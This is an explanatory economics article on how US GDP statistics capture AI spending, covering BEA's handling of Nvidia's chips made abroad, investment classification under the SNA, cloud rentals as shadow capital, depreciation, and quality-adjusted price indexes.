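BEA is right to subtract the $50,000 that the data center owner pays. But that price includes $30,000 of American design value, and BEA never recorded an export when Nvidia sold the chip to the server maker. BEA therefore subtracts the design value without having added it.

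Most American companies that manufacture abroad don't create this problem. When Apple imports an iPhone, the import is valued at only what Apple paid the manufacturer, Foxconn, and Apple's markup is part of the American retail price. When Apple sells phones abroad, its foreign affiliates usually send the markup home as a payment for intellectual property, which BEA counts as an export. But Nvidia sells its chips to other companies while the chips are still abroad, and the buyers pay for a physical product, not a license.

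### The international rule and BEA's reply

Under the sixth edition of the International Monetary Fund manual that countries use to record foreign trade, a company that owns goods made abroad and sells them abroad should count as an exporter, even if the goods never enter its own country. In the example, BEA would record a $10,000 import when Nvidia takes ownership of the chip and a $40,000 export when Nvidia sells it. The $50,000 server would bring total imports to $60,000. GDP would then rise by $30,000, which is the $50,000 of investment plus the $40,000 of exports minus the $60,000 of imports.

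BEA discussed this rule in 2014 but decided not to change its main accounts. One obstacle was collecting the data. There was also political opposition. Critics told the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal statistics, that counting overseas production as American exports would interfere with efforts to promote domestic manufacturing. The Fund's seventh edition, from 2025, is more explicit that sales like Nvidia's should count as exports of goods. Even if BEA adopts it, the change could take years, since BEA needed five years after the United Nations last revised its matching guidelines.

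Epoch AI asked BEA to confirm its analysis. BEA replied that customs documents don't cover a foreign contractor's purchases of materials from other foreign companies, or sales from the contractor's country to a third country, "as the goods do not cross the US border". It said other sources don't have this information either. The reply supports Epoch AI's explanation of why the exports are missing, but doesn't include an estimate of their size.

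Epoch AI checked the other categories where BEA might count Nvidia's value. Exports of intellectual property rose by $45 billion from 2023 to 2025, but about 65 percent of the increase came from tax havens such as Ireland and Switzerland, while most of Nvidia's contractors are in Taiwan. Exports of computer services did not jump when Nvidia began growing rapidly. BEA also has a category for goods that an American company buys and resells abroad unchanged, but Nvidia's chips go through packaging, which turns bare silicon into a usable component. BEA's total for that category is also less than $1 billion a year.

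Taiwan doesn't count the value either. Its statisticians follow the ownership rule, so they count what Nvidia pays TSMC but not the markup Nvidia adds when it sells the chip to a server maker in Mexico. The markup is therefore missing from the combined GDP of all countries.

Carpinelli and colleagues warned in a footnote that official statistics may understate the American value added of companies whose hardware is made in foreign factories, but they didn't try to measure the effect. Epoch AI raised the same problem seven months later and presented it as one that other analysts had overlooked.

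### How large is the gap?

Nobody has data on the missing sales, so Epoch AI uses Nvidia's operating income as a substitute. It takes the worldwide figure, removes some one-off charges and keeps the share that Nvidia books in the United States. That share averaged about $30 billion a quarter in 2025. Adding the other four largest American fabless chipmakers barely changes the result. By this measure, the official growth rate of about 2 percent over the year to mid-2026 was about 0.3 percentage points too low.

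The missing value lowers the growth rate only while it keeps rising as a share of the economy. With GDP at around $33 trillion, a gap of 0.3 percentage points means the missing value rose by about $100 billion in a year.

The substitute is rough. Some chips may enter the country at cost, without Nvidia's profit in the import price, in which case BEA isn't subtracting any design value and Epoch AI's estimate is too high. On the other hand, operating income leaves out what Nvidia spends in the United States on coordinating production and shipping, which is also American output, so the estimate could be too low. (BEA already counts the cost of designing a new chip as research and development. What it misses is the income that the design earns later.)

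A more serious uncertainty is how much of Nvidia's rising profit represents extra real output. Profit can rise because Nvidia sells more or better chips, which adds to real output, or because it charges more for the same chips, which doesn't. Epoch AI's figure therefore depends on the choice of price index, as does any estimate of real computer output. The figure also assumes that the profit Nvidia books in the United States comes from work done there, but companies have some freedom over where they book profits.

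The 0.3 points can't simply be added to the estimates of AI investment's net contribution, because Nvidia also sells chips that end up in data centers in other countries. The markup on those chips is an American export, unrelated to investment in the United States. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that only about half of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. The correction for American data centers would therefore be smaller than 0.3 points, but still large compared with net contributions of 0.1 or 0.2.

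Nvidia's markup also affects Furman's calculation, because an import share based on customs values counts that markup as foreign. In Epoch AI's example, the imported server counts as 100 percent foreign, even though 60 percent of its price goes to an American company.

Nvidia claims on its website that it and its partners will add $485 billion to US GDP in 2026. The consultancy Public First calculated that figure by taking all American spending on AI infrastructure that it attributes to Nvidia and converting it into domestic value added. The figure is an amount of output in one year and includes other companies' work, so it can't be compared with a 0.3-point error in the growth rate.

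### Why domestic income includes Nvidia's profit

GDI, the measure that adds up incomes, doesn't have this gap. It includes the wages Nvidia pays its American engineers, its American profits and the taxes on them, wherever the chips are when Nvidia sells them. If both measures were otherwise accurate, GDI would grow about 0.3 percentage points faster than GDP while the gap was widening.

Other errors are too large for this to be a useful test. Epoch AI notes that GDI was 0.9 percent below GDP in the first quarter of 2026, even though it includes income that GDP misses. One reason is that people underreport income to tax authorities, which BEA can only partly correct for. Real GDI grew 0.1 percentage points faster than GDP in the third quarter of 2026, but that is well within the usual noise. The average of GDP and GDI that BEA publishes is worth watching during the AI boom because it includes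 half of Nvidia's missing value.

### Could the gap reach two points by 2028?

Epoch AI also calculates that if Nvidia's operating income kept growing exponentially at its recent pace, measured GDP growth would be 1.78 percentage points too low by the last quarter of 2028. An error that large would hide much of an AI-driven acceleration from anyone who watched only GDP.

In an economy of today's size, this assumption requires the missing value to increase by about $600 billion in one year. Goldman Sachs expects annualized American spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to rise from over $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion at the end of 2027, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Nvidia's American profits would therefore have to grow by more in a year than Goldman expects all of that spending to grow. Nvidia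 also sells to other countries, so this isn't impossible, but it would require a much faster boom than Goldman forecasts.

Moving production to the United States could also shrink the gap, but only if enough of the supply chain moves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reports that TSMC's Phoenix plant is producing wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in volume, but that crucial packaging steps remain abroad. After packaging, Nvidia can still sell those chips to a foreign server maker, and the statistics would still miss its markup. If packaging and server assembly also moved, Nvidia would sell the chips inside the United States and BEA would count the markup as part of domestic investment.

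### Goldman's missing $115 billion

Goldman Sachs had argued in 2025 that official statistics missed much of AI's contribution, but for a different reason. Its analysts published two versions of the argument.

In March 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts found that the annual revenue of public companies involved in building AI infrastructure had risen by over $340 billion since 2022, while real investment in the related GDP categories had risen by only $42 billion (extract in Slashdot's *Goldman Sachs*, 2025). About half of the revenue increase should not appear in real US GDP, because $130 billion came from other countries and $30 billion from higher profit margins. The analysts thought that BEA's methods understated AI's effect by about another $100 billion, which left $50 billion unexplained.

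In September, they estimated that AI had raised "true" GDP by $160 billion since 2022. They started from a $400 billion increase in revenue and subtracted price increases, imported inputs, and foreign sales of equipment made abroad. Official GDP included only $45 billion of this, leaving about $115 billion uncounted, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*. AI had added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, of which official statistics included 0.1.

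Goldman's explanation is that BEA treats semiconductors as intermediate inputs. That makes sense for a chip in a laptop, because the laptop's price includes the chip. But when a company buys chips for its own data center, there may be no later sale that includes them. If those chips are imported, BEA then subtracts the import without recording any offsetting investment, as Briefly's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP* explains.

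Goldman and Epoch AI agree that measured GDP is too low and that BEA subtracts imports without adding a matching entry. But Goldman says the missing entry is part of the investment, while in Epoch AI's example BEA records the investment in full and misses the export.

Both errors can affect the same chip. Suppose an American company buys Epoch AI's chip from a foreign distributor for $40,000 and installs it in a server it builds for its own use. If BEA treats the chip as an intermediate input, it subtracts $40,000 as an import and adds nothing, although Nvidia's design work should have raised GDP by $30,000. Measured GDP is then $70,000 too low, because it omits $40,000 of investment and $30,000 of exports.

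For complete servers, Epoch AI's explanation fits the data better. Investment in computers and net computer imports have risen together, each to around $400 billion a year, which would be unlikely if BEA were missing much of the investment in imported servers. Goldman's argument applies only to chips that reach the final user separately, and the customs data suggest that most graphics processing units arrive as part of something larger. In Goldman's own March figures, the US supply of semiconductors had increased by a little over $35 billion since 2022, only about a third of the $100 billion that its analysts thought BEA was missing. They attributed the rest mainly to cloud services, which BEA also treats mostly as intermediate inputs.

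Adding Goldman's $115 billion to Epoch AI's estimate would probably count some output twice. Goldman starts from the revenue of companies that supply AI infrastructure and subtracts the foreign part, so its "true" figure should already include some of Nvidia's markup on chips for American customers. Goldman's measure is narrower in two other ways. It excludes equipment made and sold abroad, while Epoch AI counts Nvidia's American profit on those sales as missing US output. It also removes price increases, which Epoch AI's use of profits may leave in.

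Goldman now mentions both undercounted chips and imports when it explains why AI adds so little to official growth. In a November 2026 forecast reported by Reuters, it expects AI-related investment to add 0.6 percentage points to US growth in 2027 if it counts semiconductor investment, and 0.2 points if it doesn't. Including semiconductors raises the growth of business investment by 1 point, which adds less than 0.2 points to GDP growth. The two estimates differ by 0.4 points, which suggests that Goldman also subtracts less for imports when it counts the chips.

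## Which AI spending counts as investment, and which as a running cost?

Goldman's complaint about semiconductors concerns whether BEA should count them as investment or as intermediate inputs. BEA faces the same choice for almost everything else that companies buy or build for AI.

In the earlier example of the software designer with the AI code generator, GDP was $100. If the designer had paid the same $25 for a two-year license instead of three months' use, the license would be an asset, and GDP would be $125. The AI company earns $25 either way, but BEA doesn't subtract the purchase of an asset when it calculates the designer's value added.

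Classification also matters for work that a company does for itself. If a company pays its engineers to write a program for its own use, there is no sale for BEA to record, so BEA has to decide whether the program is an asset. If it is, BEA adds the program's cost to both investment and the company's output. If not, BEA treats the engineers' wages as part of the cost of whatever the company sells.

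### How the rules treat each kind of spending

BEA's rules largely follow the System of National Accounts (SNA), a standard that the United Nations publishes with other international bodies. The latest revision dates from 2025, and countries are supposed to adopt it in 2029 or 2030.

| Spending | Treatment now | What the 2025 SNA changes |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that a company buys | Investment | Nothing |
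| Purchased software | Investment if the license lasts more than a year | Clarifies that one-year licenses that renew automatically count too |
| Software written in-house | Investment, valued at cost | Encourages separate figures for AI software |
| Training a model | Investment, as research and development or in-house software | Same as for in-house software |
| Data collected for a company's own use | Running cost | Investment, if the company uses the data for more than a year |
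| Cloud computing | Running cost for the customer | Investment by the customer under some long contracts |
| Pay-per-use access to a model | Running cost | Nothing |
| Staff retraining | Running cost | Nothing |

In-house software has no market price, so BEA values it at what it cost to make. Highfill and colleagues give the example of a telephone company that does $50 of research and then uses the results to write a $50 customer-service program. BEA records $100 of investment and $100 of operating surplus, even though no customer has paid anything. Investment in in-house software rose from $75.3 billion in 2020 to $97.4 billion in 2024, according to FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025).

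Because software is valued at cost, recorded investment in dollars halves if a coding assistant lets a company write the same program for half the money. Real investment stays the same only if the price index also falls by half.

BEA also values model training at cost, including the researchers' pay. It counts AI research as investment, which conflicts with the claim in Brookings' *Counting AI* that national accounts mostly miss spending on model building. The confusion may come from companies' own financial reports, which treat most research as an expense. BEA relies for its research figures on National Science Foundation surveys, which haven't covered AI consistently since 2019, when 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research.

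A fixed asset has to stay in use for more than a year, and it's debatable whether a trained model does. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, an improved version in October and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the following February. Treating the spending as investment is still reasonable, because customers can keep using an old model after a new one appears, and some of the research carries over to the new one. But the asset may lose its value quickly.

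The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the new SNA, suggests that it may be right to assume a longer life for an AI program that learns from experience, because it can improve with use. The draft doesn't count that improvement as new investment, since it costs the owner very little.

### Data as an asset

The biggest change in the new SNA is for data that organizations collect for themselves. At present, a database counts as an asset only if it is made for sale. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) estimates for BEA what would happen if databases made for internal use counted too.

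BEA's method starts by estimating the share of each occupation's working time that goes into creating lasting data, based on job descriptions and online job advertisements. The share is 90 percent for data entry keyers, 60 percent for database administrators and 40 percent for data scientists. BEA multiplies each occupation's share by its wages, then scales up the result to cover other costs such as equipment and purchased services.

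By this method, American companies and governments invested $875 billion in data in 2024, up from $205 billion in 1997. The 2024 figure is about nine times that for in-house software and equals roughly 3 percent of GDP. Counting this spending as investment would have raised average GDP growth between 2002 and 2024 by only 0.07 percentage points a year, from 2.14 to 2.21 percent. The effect is small because data investment was already large at the start and grew by about 4.5 percent a year, some 2.4 points faster than the economy. Multiplying that 2.4-point difference by data's 3 percent share of GDP gives about 0.07 points.

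Little of this data investment reflects an AI boom. Much of the data comes from ordinary office work, including bookkeeping and insurance claims. Santiago Calderón leaves out data created during research because BEA already counts research as investment, so the investment figures probably already include many of the datasets that AI laboratories assemble for training. Under the draft SNA chapter, statisticians can also include data in the cost of an AI program if the developer assembled the data only for that program and can't reuse it.

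Counting data as a capital asset would change explanations of GDP growth more than the growth rate itself. Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner find in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S* that it raises the contribution of information technology capital to GDP growth by about a third. Total factor productivity growth falls slightly, according to BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*, because the extra capital accounts for some of the growth that statisticians had attributed to productivity.

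### Cloud contracts and retraining

Under the draft SNA chapter, a cloud customer counts as the economic owner of a server if it has a long contract for dedicated access and bears the operating risk. The contract is then a financial lease, much like buying the server on credit. If both companies are in the United States, this moves the investment from the provider to the customer without changing total US investment.

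Most AI customers don't have such contracts. They pay for the computing they use on shared machines, and these payments remain a running cost. A participant in the consultation on the chapter objected that it didn't explain AI services. In response, the drafters proposed mentioning AI computing services in the paragraph on cloud computing, according to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*.

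The new SNA also doesn't count retraining as investment. A company that teaches its claims staff to work with an AI model may benefit for years, but BEA treats the trainers' fees and the employees' time as running costs. It treats the cost of redesigning the workflow around the model the same way. This makes productivity look worse than it is while companies are adapting, and better than it is once the benefits arrive.

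### Capital that companies rent

As more companies use AI through the cloud, investment figures for their industries say less and less about how much AI they use. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, try to correct for this. They divide the economy into a sector that produces AI and a sector that uses it, and they sort companies' AI spending into these types:

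- **Type 1** is software, trained models, data and research that a company creates for itself. The SNA treats these as investment, although agencies don't yet measure data fully.
- **Type 2a** is cloud computing and model access that a company uses up in current production, as when an insurer pays for a model to process claims.
- **Type 2b** is the same services bought to build something lasting, such as a customized model. Bontadini and colleagues would add these bills to the cost of the resulting asset.
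- **Type 3** is retraining, process redesign and other reorganization, which official accounts leave out.

Their correction applies to Type 2a. They treat the insurer's bill as rent for servers and models that the provider owns, which they call "shadow" capital because it doesn't appear in the insurer's accounts:

payments for AI cloud services = rental price of AI capital × shadow capital

If the insurer pays $6 million a year, and renting a dollar's worth of AI capital costs 30 cents a year, the insurer is using $20 million of shadow capital. Bontadini and colleagues then add the payments to the income that the insurer's own AI capital earns:

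corrected ratio of AI capital income to labor income = (recorded AI capital income + payments for AI cloud services) ÷ labor income

Suppose the insurer pays $50 million in wages and its own AI software earns $2 million. The recorded ratio is 2 ÷ 50, or 4 percent, but adding $6 million to the software's earnings corrects it to (2 + 6) ÷ 50, or 16 percent.

Bontadini and colleagues make the opposite correction for AI producers, subtracting the $6 million from the cloud provider's recorded profits, which currently include it. The two corrections roughly cancel in national totals, so AI capital's share of national income can look stable while AI spreads from one industry to the next.

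The correction is probably too large because it treats the entire bill as income from capital, even though some of the money pays for the provider's staff and electricity.

Revenue from model access and AI cloud computing was still small in 2025. Bontadini and colleagues put it at $20 billion and $27 billion worldwide, respectively, compared with $180 billion for AI chips. They project that revenue from model access and cloud computing will reach almost $1.2 trillion by 2035, though they describe the projections as illustrative.

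### Two signs that AI is spreading

Bontadini and colleagues propose two indicators of how far AI has spread. One is the rental price of AI capital. It falls as AI producers become more productive, and the lower price gives other companies a reason to use more AI. The other is AI capital's share of income, especially in industries that use AI but don't make it.

The income share is difficult to interpret because cheaper AI can raise or lower it. The direction depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift from labor to AI capital when AI gets cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, spending on AI rises relative to spending on labor, and if it is below 1, spending on AI falls relative to spending on labor because the extra AI companies buy doesn't make up for the lower price.

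For computers, software and communication equipment, Bontadini and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 0.6. If the price of this equipment falls by 10 percent relative to wages, companies use about 6 percent more of it per hour of labor, and spending on it drops by about 4 percent relative to the wage bill. In one of their simulations, prices fall by 10 percent a year and the equipment's share of costs shrinks to nothing within 30 years, while labor's share rises.

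So AI could spread rapidly while its share of income fell. But the estimate behind this covers the United States and eleven European countries from 1998 to 2019, and AI may replace workers more easily than earlier computers did. A strong rise in AI's share of income outside the AI industry would be a sign that it is replacing workers more easily.

No such rise was visible by 2024. In the American data, the income share of software capital has climbed steeply since 2017, but mostly in the industries that produce software. Adding cloud payments makes the increase in other industries noticeably larger. But those payments also cover ordinary cloud computing, so the adjustment can't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

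### Buying or renting $10 million of computing

A hypothetical insurer with 500 employees has sales of $100 million. It buys $30 million of goods and services from other companies, so its value added is $70 million. This year it also spends $10 million on AI, either on its own servers or on cloud services. The example assumes for now that everything comes from American suppliers, that the cloud provider has spare servers, and that the AI hasn't yet affected the insurer's sales.

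| | Before | Buys servers | Rents from the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's sales | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Insurer's intermediate inputs | $30m | $30m | $40m |
| Insurer's value added | $70m | $70m | $60m |
| Insurer's investment | $0 | $10m | $0 |
| Extra value added at suppliers | – | $10m | $10m |
| Change in GDP | – | +$10m | $0 |
| Insurer's value added per employee | $140,000 | $140,000 | $120,000 |

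Buying servers adds $10 million to GDP, while renting them adds nothing because the cloud provider's value added rises by as much as the insurer's falls. If the AI also brought in $10 million of extra sales to households, GDP would rise by $20 million with purchased servers and $10 million with rented ones.

Most servers are imported, which narrows the gap considerably. If the import share is 90 percent, as Furman assumes for computers, BEA would subtract $9 million for imports, so buying the servers would add $1 million to GDP.

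The national investment figures also include rented servers. If the provider needs new machines to serve the insurer, they count as investment when the provider buys them. At a rental price of 30 cents a year per dollar of capital, supplying $10 million of computing a year takes about $33 million of equipment. The investment appears in the technology industry, not in insurance, possibly several quarters before the insurer signs up.

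The insurer's measured productivity also depends on the choice. Renting cuts value added per employee by 14 percent, although the staff do the same work. An economist comparing industries could easily conclude that AI was making insurers less productive.

Total factor productivity, which accounts for capital as well as labor, is harder to judge. Bontadini and colleagues point out two opposing errors. Treating the cloud bill as a running cost lowers the insurer's value added, which makes productivity look too low. Leaving out the shadow capital makes productivity look too high, because the insurer appears to use less capital than it does. They expect the first error to be larger while cloud use is growing fast.

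In this example, the two errors cancel. Recorded value added falls by 14 percent with no change in capital, so total factor productivity falls by about 14 percent. If BEA treated the bill as rent for capital, value added would stay at $70 million, but the insurer would be using $10 million more of capital services, equal to 14 percent of its value added, so productivity would fall by the same amount. The bias that Bontadini and colleagues expect would therefore need another cause, such as a gap between the cloud bill and the value of the capital services behind it. Value added per employee is distorted even without such a gap.

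### What remains after depreciation

GDP is called "gross" because it includes investment that only replaces worn-out or obsolete equipment. Net domestic product (NDP) subtracts depreciation, so it better measures what an economy could consume without running down its capital.

Short-lived assets add much less to net domestic product (NDP) than to GDP, because NDP subtracts depreciation. In its experimental estimates of investment in data, BEA assumes that data lasts five years on average, as software does, and writes off a third of its remaining value each year. Investment in data was worth about 3 percent of GDP in 2024, but depreciation on existing data was about 2.5 percent, so counting data as an asset would add only about half a percent to NDP.

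Nobody knows how long AI chips will stay useful. In their financial reports for 2025, large cloud companies generally assumed that servers last five or six years. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two to three years was more realistic, because Nvidia releases better chips so often. Even a chip that still runs well loses value if a new one does the same work with much less electricity.

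The next table shows what happens in the first year when a company spends $100 on servers, assuming the servers lose value evenly over their lives. It leaves out whatever they help to produce.

| Assumed life | First-year depreciation | Added to NDP if made in the US | Added to NDP if 90 percent imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $17 | $83 | −$7 |
| 5 years | $20 | $80 | −$10 |
| 3 years | $33 | $67 | −$23 |
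| 2 years | $50 | $50 | −$40 |

The last column is negative because the imported servers add only $10 to GDP when the company installs them, while NDP is reduced by depreciation on the full $100. The servers have to help produce at least $7 to $40 of extra output that year to keep NDP from falling. BEA's usual method would make the first-year loss bigger because it depreciates assets fastest when they are new.

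The gap between GDP and NDP also widens as the stock of servers builds up. If the company spends $100 on servers every year and they last six years, depreciation rises from $17 in the first year to $100 in the sixth, and from then on the purchases only replace old machines. If the servers last only two years, the company reaches that point in the second year.

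## How do price indexes change the real figures?

The insurer's $10 million of computing was an amount in current dollars. BEA reports growth in real terms, so when spending on servers rises, it also has to decide how much of the increase is a higher price and how much is more computing. It divides spending by a deflator:

real quantity = spending in current dollars ÷ price index

If spending rises from 100 to 140 while prices rise by 5 percent, the real quantity rises to 140 ÷ 1.05, or 133.3. If prices instead fall by 10 percent, the real quantity rises to 140 ÷ 0.90, or 155.6. The price change is hard to measure because this year's server is rarely the same product as last year's.

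### How statisticians adjust for quality

One method compares only matched models, those on sale in both periods. Suppose a server costs $10,000 in both years, and in the second year a new one arrives that costs $12,000 and is twice as fast. The matched-model index stays flat because the only server on sale in both years costs the same. A company that switches to the new model therefore appears to buy 20 percent more in real terms, although its new server is twice as fast.

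The matched-model method works better if the seller cuts the old server's price to compete with the new one. At $6,000, the old server would offer the same speed per dollar as the new one, and the index would fall by 40 percent. The method misses the improvement when sellers keep the old price until they withdraw the model.

The other common method, a hedonic regression, estimates what buyers pay for each feature. A simple version for servers is

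ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(speed) + *c* × ln(memory) + *d* × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

Here *b* and *c* show how price varies with speed and memory, and *d* shows how much prices changed for a server with given features. If doubling the speed raises the price by 50 percent in the regression, the new server would have cost $15,000 in the first year. It actually costs $12,000, so the quality-adjusted price fell by 20 percent, and the new server counts as 50 percent more real investment than the old one. The increase is smaller than the gain in speed because the regression measures what buyers pay for speed, and in this example they pay only 50 percent more for a server that is twice as fast.

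Bontadini and colleagues argue that such regressions suit AI poorly because they need a stable list of measurable features, while AI often improves in jumps from new designs or larger scale. Entirely new products are even harder to account for in a price index. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, cite the economist Jerry Hausman's finding that the official US price index for telephone services rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it left out mobile phones.

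### Growth on paper

An error in a price index can distort measured growth if it affects investment and imports differently. Suppose a country imports all its servers, and both server investment and server imports rise from 100 to 140. The country produced none of these servers, so their contribution to growth should be zero. But if the investment price index falls by 10 percent and the import price index rises by 5 percent, real investment reaches 155.6 and real imports only 133.3. In an economy with a GDP of 10,000, the difference adds about 0.2 percentage points to measured growth. If instead the investment index rose and the import index fell, measured growth would be too low.

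BEA partly guards against this. In 1991, it introduced a separate price index for imported computers and used it both for imports and for the imported computers within investment. The published computer price indexes for investment and imports still differ. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, computer prices rose 5.0 percent in BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026) and 7.8 percent in BEA's *Imports of goods* (2026).

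Some of that gap is probably genuine, because the import category includes parts and household computers, while the investment category includes American-made machines and dealers' margins. Computer imports were running at $436 billion a year in BEA's data for the end of 2025, or about 1.4 percent of GDP. Even if the whole 2.8-point gap were an error, it would add only 0.04 points to growth over the year.

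The effect can be larger in a single quarter. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, import prices rose by 5.2 percent and investment prices by 3.3 percent. That gap could have added about 0.1 percentage points to annualized growth, while Soto and colleagues estimated a net contribution of 0.73 points for the same quarter.

### Why real components don't add up

BEA also has to decide which year's prices to use when it combines computers with everything else. Consider an economy that makes only computers and bread:

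| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 10 at $1,000 | 20 at $500 |
| Loaves of bread | 10,000 at $1 | 10,000 at $1 |
| Nominal GDP | $20,000 | $20,000 |

At the first year's prices, output grows by 50 percent, from $20,000 to $30,000. At the second year's prices, it grows by only 33 percent, from $15,000 to $20,000, because computers have less weight in the total. BEA uses the Fisher formula, which takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, √(1.5 × 1.333) = 1.414, or growth of 41 percent. It then links each period's growth to the next in a chain.

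In first-year dollars, real GDP in the second year is therefore $28,284, but real computer output of $20,000 and real bread output of $10,000 add up to $30,000. The totals differ even though each figure is correct by its own formula. For the same reason, an analyst can't find AI's net contribution by subtracting chained-dollar imports from chained-dollar investment.

Computers are the extreme case because their price has fallen so much. BEA's annual price index for computer investment was 813,997 in 1959 and 100 in 2017. At 1959 prices, $1 million of computers bought in 2017 would count as $8.1 billion. If BEA valued everything at 1959 prices, GDP in 2017 would consist almost entirely of computers.

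### Did official prices fall too slowly?

For computers, BEA uses quality-adjusted producer prices, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began publishing in 1991. Grimm, Moulton and Wasshausen (2005) noted in *Information-Processing Equipment and Software in the National Accounts* that BEA's indexes for computers, software and communication equipment all included at least some quality adjustment.

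From 1959 to 2025, the computer price index fell by an average of nearly 13 percent a year. But in the first quarter of 2025 it was at 102.7, slightly above its 2017 level, so by the official measure computers were no cheaper than about eight years earlier.

Korinek and McKelvey's figures for spending and computing capacity imply that the cost of a unit of AI computing fell by a little over 20 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, which is very different from the trend in BEA's price index. This isn't a direct test of the index, because the index covers all kinds of computers and Korinek and McKelvey assume that the rental price of each type of chip stays constant. Epoch AI says that real computer investment has grown faster than nominal investment because chips and servers have improved. But BEA's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026) shows that computer prices rose in three of the four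 quarters of 2025, so real investment grew slightly more slowly than spending that year.

Such an error has happened before. In 2018, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel showed that official price indexes for semiconductors had substantially understated how fast quality-adjusted prices were falling. Korinek and McKelvey, who recount this finding, also cite research that concluded errors of this kind were real but too small to explain the slowdown in American productivity growth.

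Part of the reason is that many of these errors cancel. If BEA lowers its estimate of the price of a chip that goes into an American laptop, the chipmaker's real output rises, but so do the laptop maker's real inputs. GDP changes only if the price of the finished laptop was wrong too. Similarly, if BEA lowers its estimate of the price of an imported server, real investment and real imports both rise.

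Morningstar attributes its extra 0.2 points for 2025 to BEA's "undermeasurement" of investment in information technology equipment. This correction is hard to assess because Morningstar gives no method and doesn't say whether BEA got prices wrong or missed some purchases.

Price errors would have to be large to hide 0.2 points of GDP growth. Computer investment is around $400 billion a year, or about 1.2 percent of GDP, so BEA would have to overstate its price growth by about 17 percentage points in one year. Including networking gear would lower the required error somewhat. The calculation also assumes that import prices are correct. If BEA makes the same mistake for imports and 90 percent of computers come from abroad, nearly all of the correction disappears. The extra 0.2 points may exist, but Morningstar's article isn't enough evidence for them.

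### The memory shortage of 2026

Computer prices began to rise quickly in 2026. BEA's price index for computer investment rose at an annual rate of 14 percent in the first quarter. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) gives a rate of 13.1 percent for the third quarter, based on the first official estimate.

Data centers were competing for a limited supply of chips, especially memory. Econbrowser's *October Import Prices Up* (2026) shows that import prices for semiconductors and other electronic components rose by 33 percent in logarithmic terms, or about 39 percent in ordinary terms, between January and October. BLS's *Import Price Index (End Use)* (2026) shows that prices for imported computers and parts, excluding semiconductors, rose by 9.5 percent between June and October.

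Consumers paid more as well. Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added 0.3 percentage points to BEA's measure of annual core inflation, which excludes food and energy. It also quoted an analyst at the investment bank Stifel who said that the prices of technology goods were rising faster than wages for the first time in 65 years.

These price increases aren't necessarily errors, because a memory module that costs more for the same capacity is more expensive by any method of quality adjustment. But they reduce the real growth that a given amount of spending produces. If spending on computers rises by 50 percent and prices rise by 13 percent, real investment grows by 33 percent. If prices had instead fallen by 13 percent, close to the long-run average, real investment would have grown by 72 percent. With computers at 1.2 percent of GDP, the gross contribution to growth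 would be 0.4 percentage points in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The net contribution would differ much less, because the same prices also apply to imports.

Software prices are harder to interpret. Carollo and colleagues find that they have risen too, and suggest that new AI features may explain part of the increase, which would mean that customers are partly paying for a better product. Bontadini and colleagues propose comparing the price of the same software with and without its AI features, which is possible for Microsoft 365. But that comparison wouldn't measure improvements in the AI features.

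### Growth of 2,600 percent a year

Korinek and McKelvey apply a much more aggressive quality adjustment to AI itself. They estimate, in several steps, that the AI sector's real output grows by about 2,600 percent a year. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, but did this study in his academic roles.)

They start with projections of how much electricity American AI data centers use. From data on the power needs of each type of chip, they calculate how many hours the chips ran and multiply those hours by rental prices. This puts spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Physical computing capacity roughly tripled each year. Their separate estimate from global chip sales, made as a check, shows even faster growth.

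They then assume that half the computing goes to research and training and half to inference, which means running a finished model for its users. They base this split on published accounts because they have little data on the real one.

Korinek and McKelvey measure the price of inference using weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than a word. Korinek and McKelvey group models by benchmark performance and track the lowest price in each group. A new top group enters the index only in the month after it appears, so its high launch price doesn't distort the result.

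On this measure, the price per token falls by 97 percent a year, so a dollar buys about 35 times as many tokens of the same quality as it did a year earlier. Models also use about 2.2 times as many tokens each year to answer benchmark questions, so a dollar buys about 16 times as many answers (35 ÷ 2.2), equivalent to a 94 percent fall in price. Because spending also increases 2.4-fold, inference output grows about 39-fold a year.

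For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Combined with growth in computing capacity, that decline raises training output almost ninefold a year.

To get from output to "AI GDP", they treat the AI sector as an island that buys electricity and labor from the rest of the economy. The chips and buildings also come from off the island, so their cost cancels out in the same way as imported servers in US GDP. For 2025, the calculation is:

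| Component | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | 164.4 |
| Data center staff | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Staff who build and run AI services | −11.0 |
| Nominal AI GDP | 250.7 |

Korinek and McKelvey calculate the revenue figure by assuming that AI companies earn 1.5 times what they spend on computing for inference. Because this estimate is based on computing rather than sales, it includes the free use of chatbots, which actual revenue figures miss.

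Nominal AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in 2025, while real AI GDP grew by 2,658 percent. The difference comes from the price index. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31.2 trillion, about as much as the whole American economy. This comparison means little, because customers would have bought only a tiny fraction of the 2025 output at those prices.

### How large is the effect on US growth?

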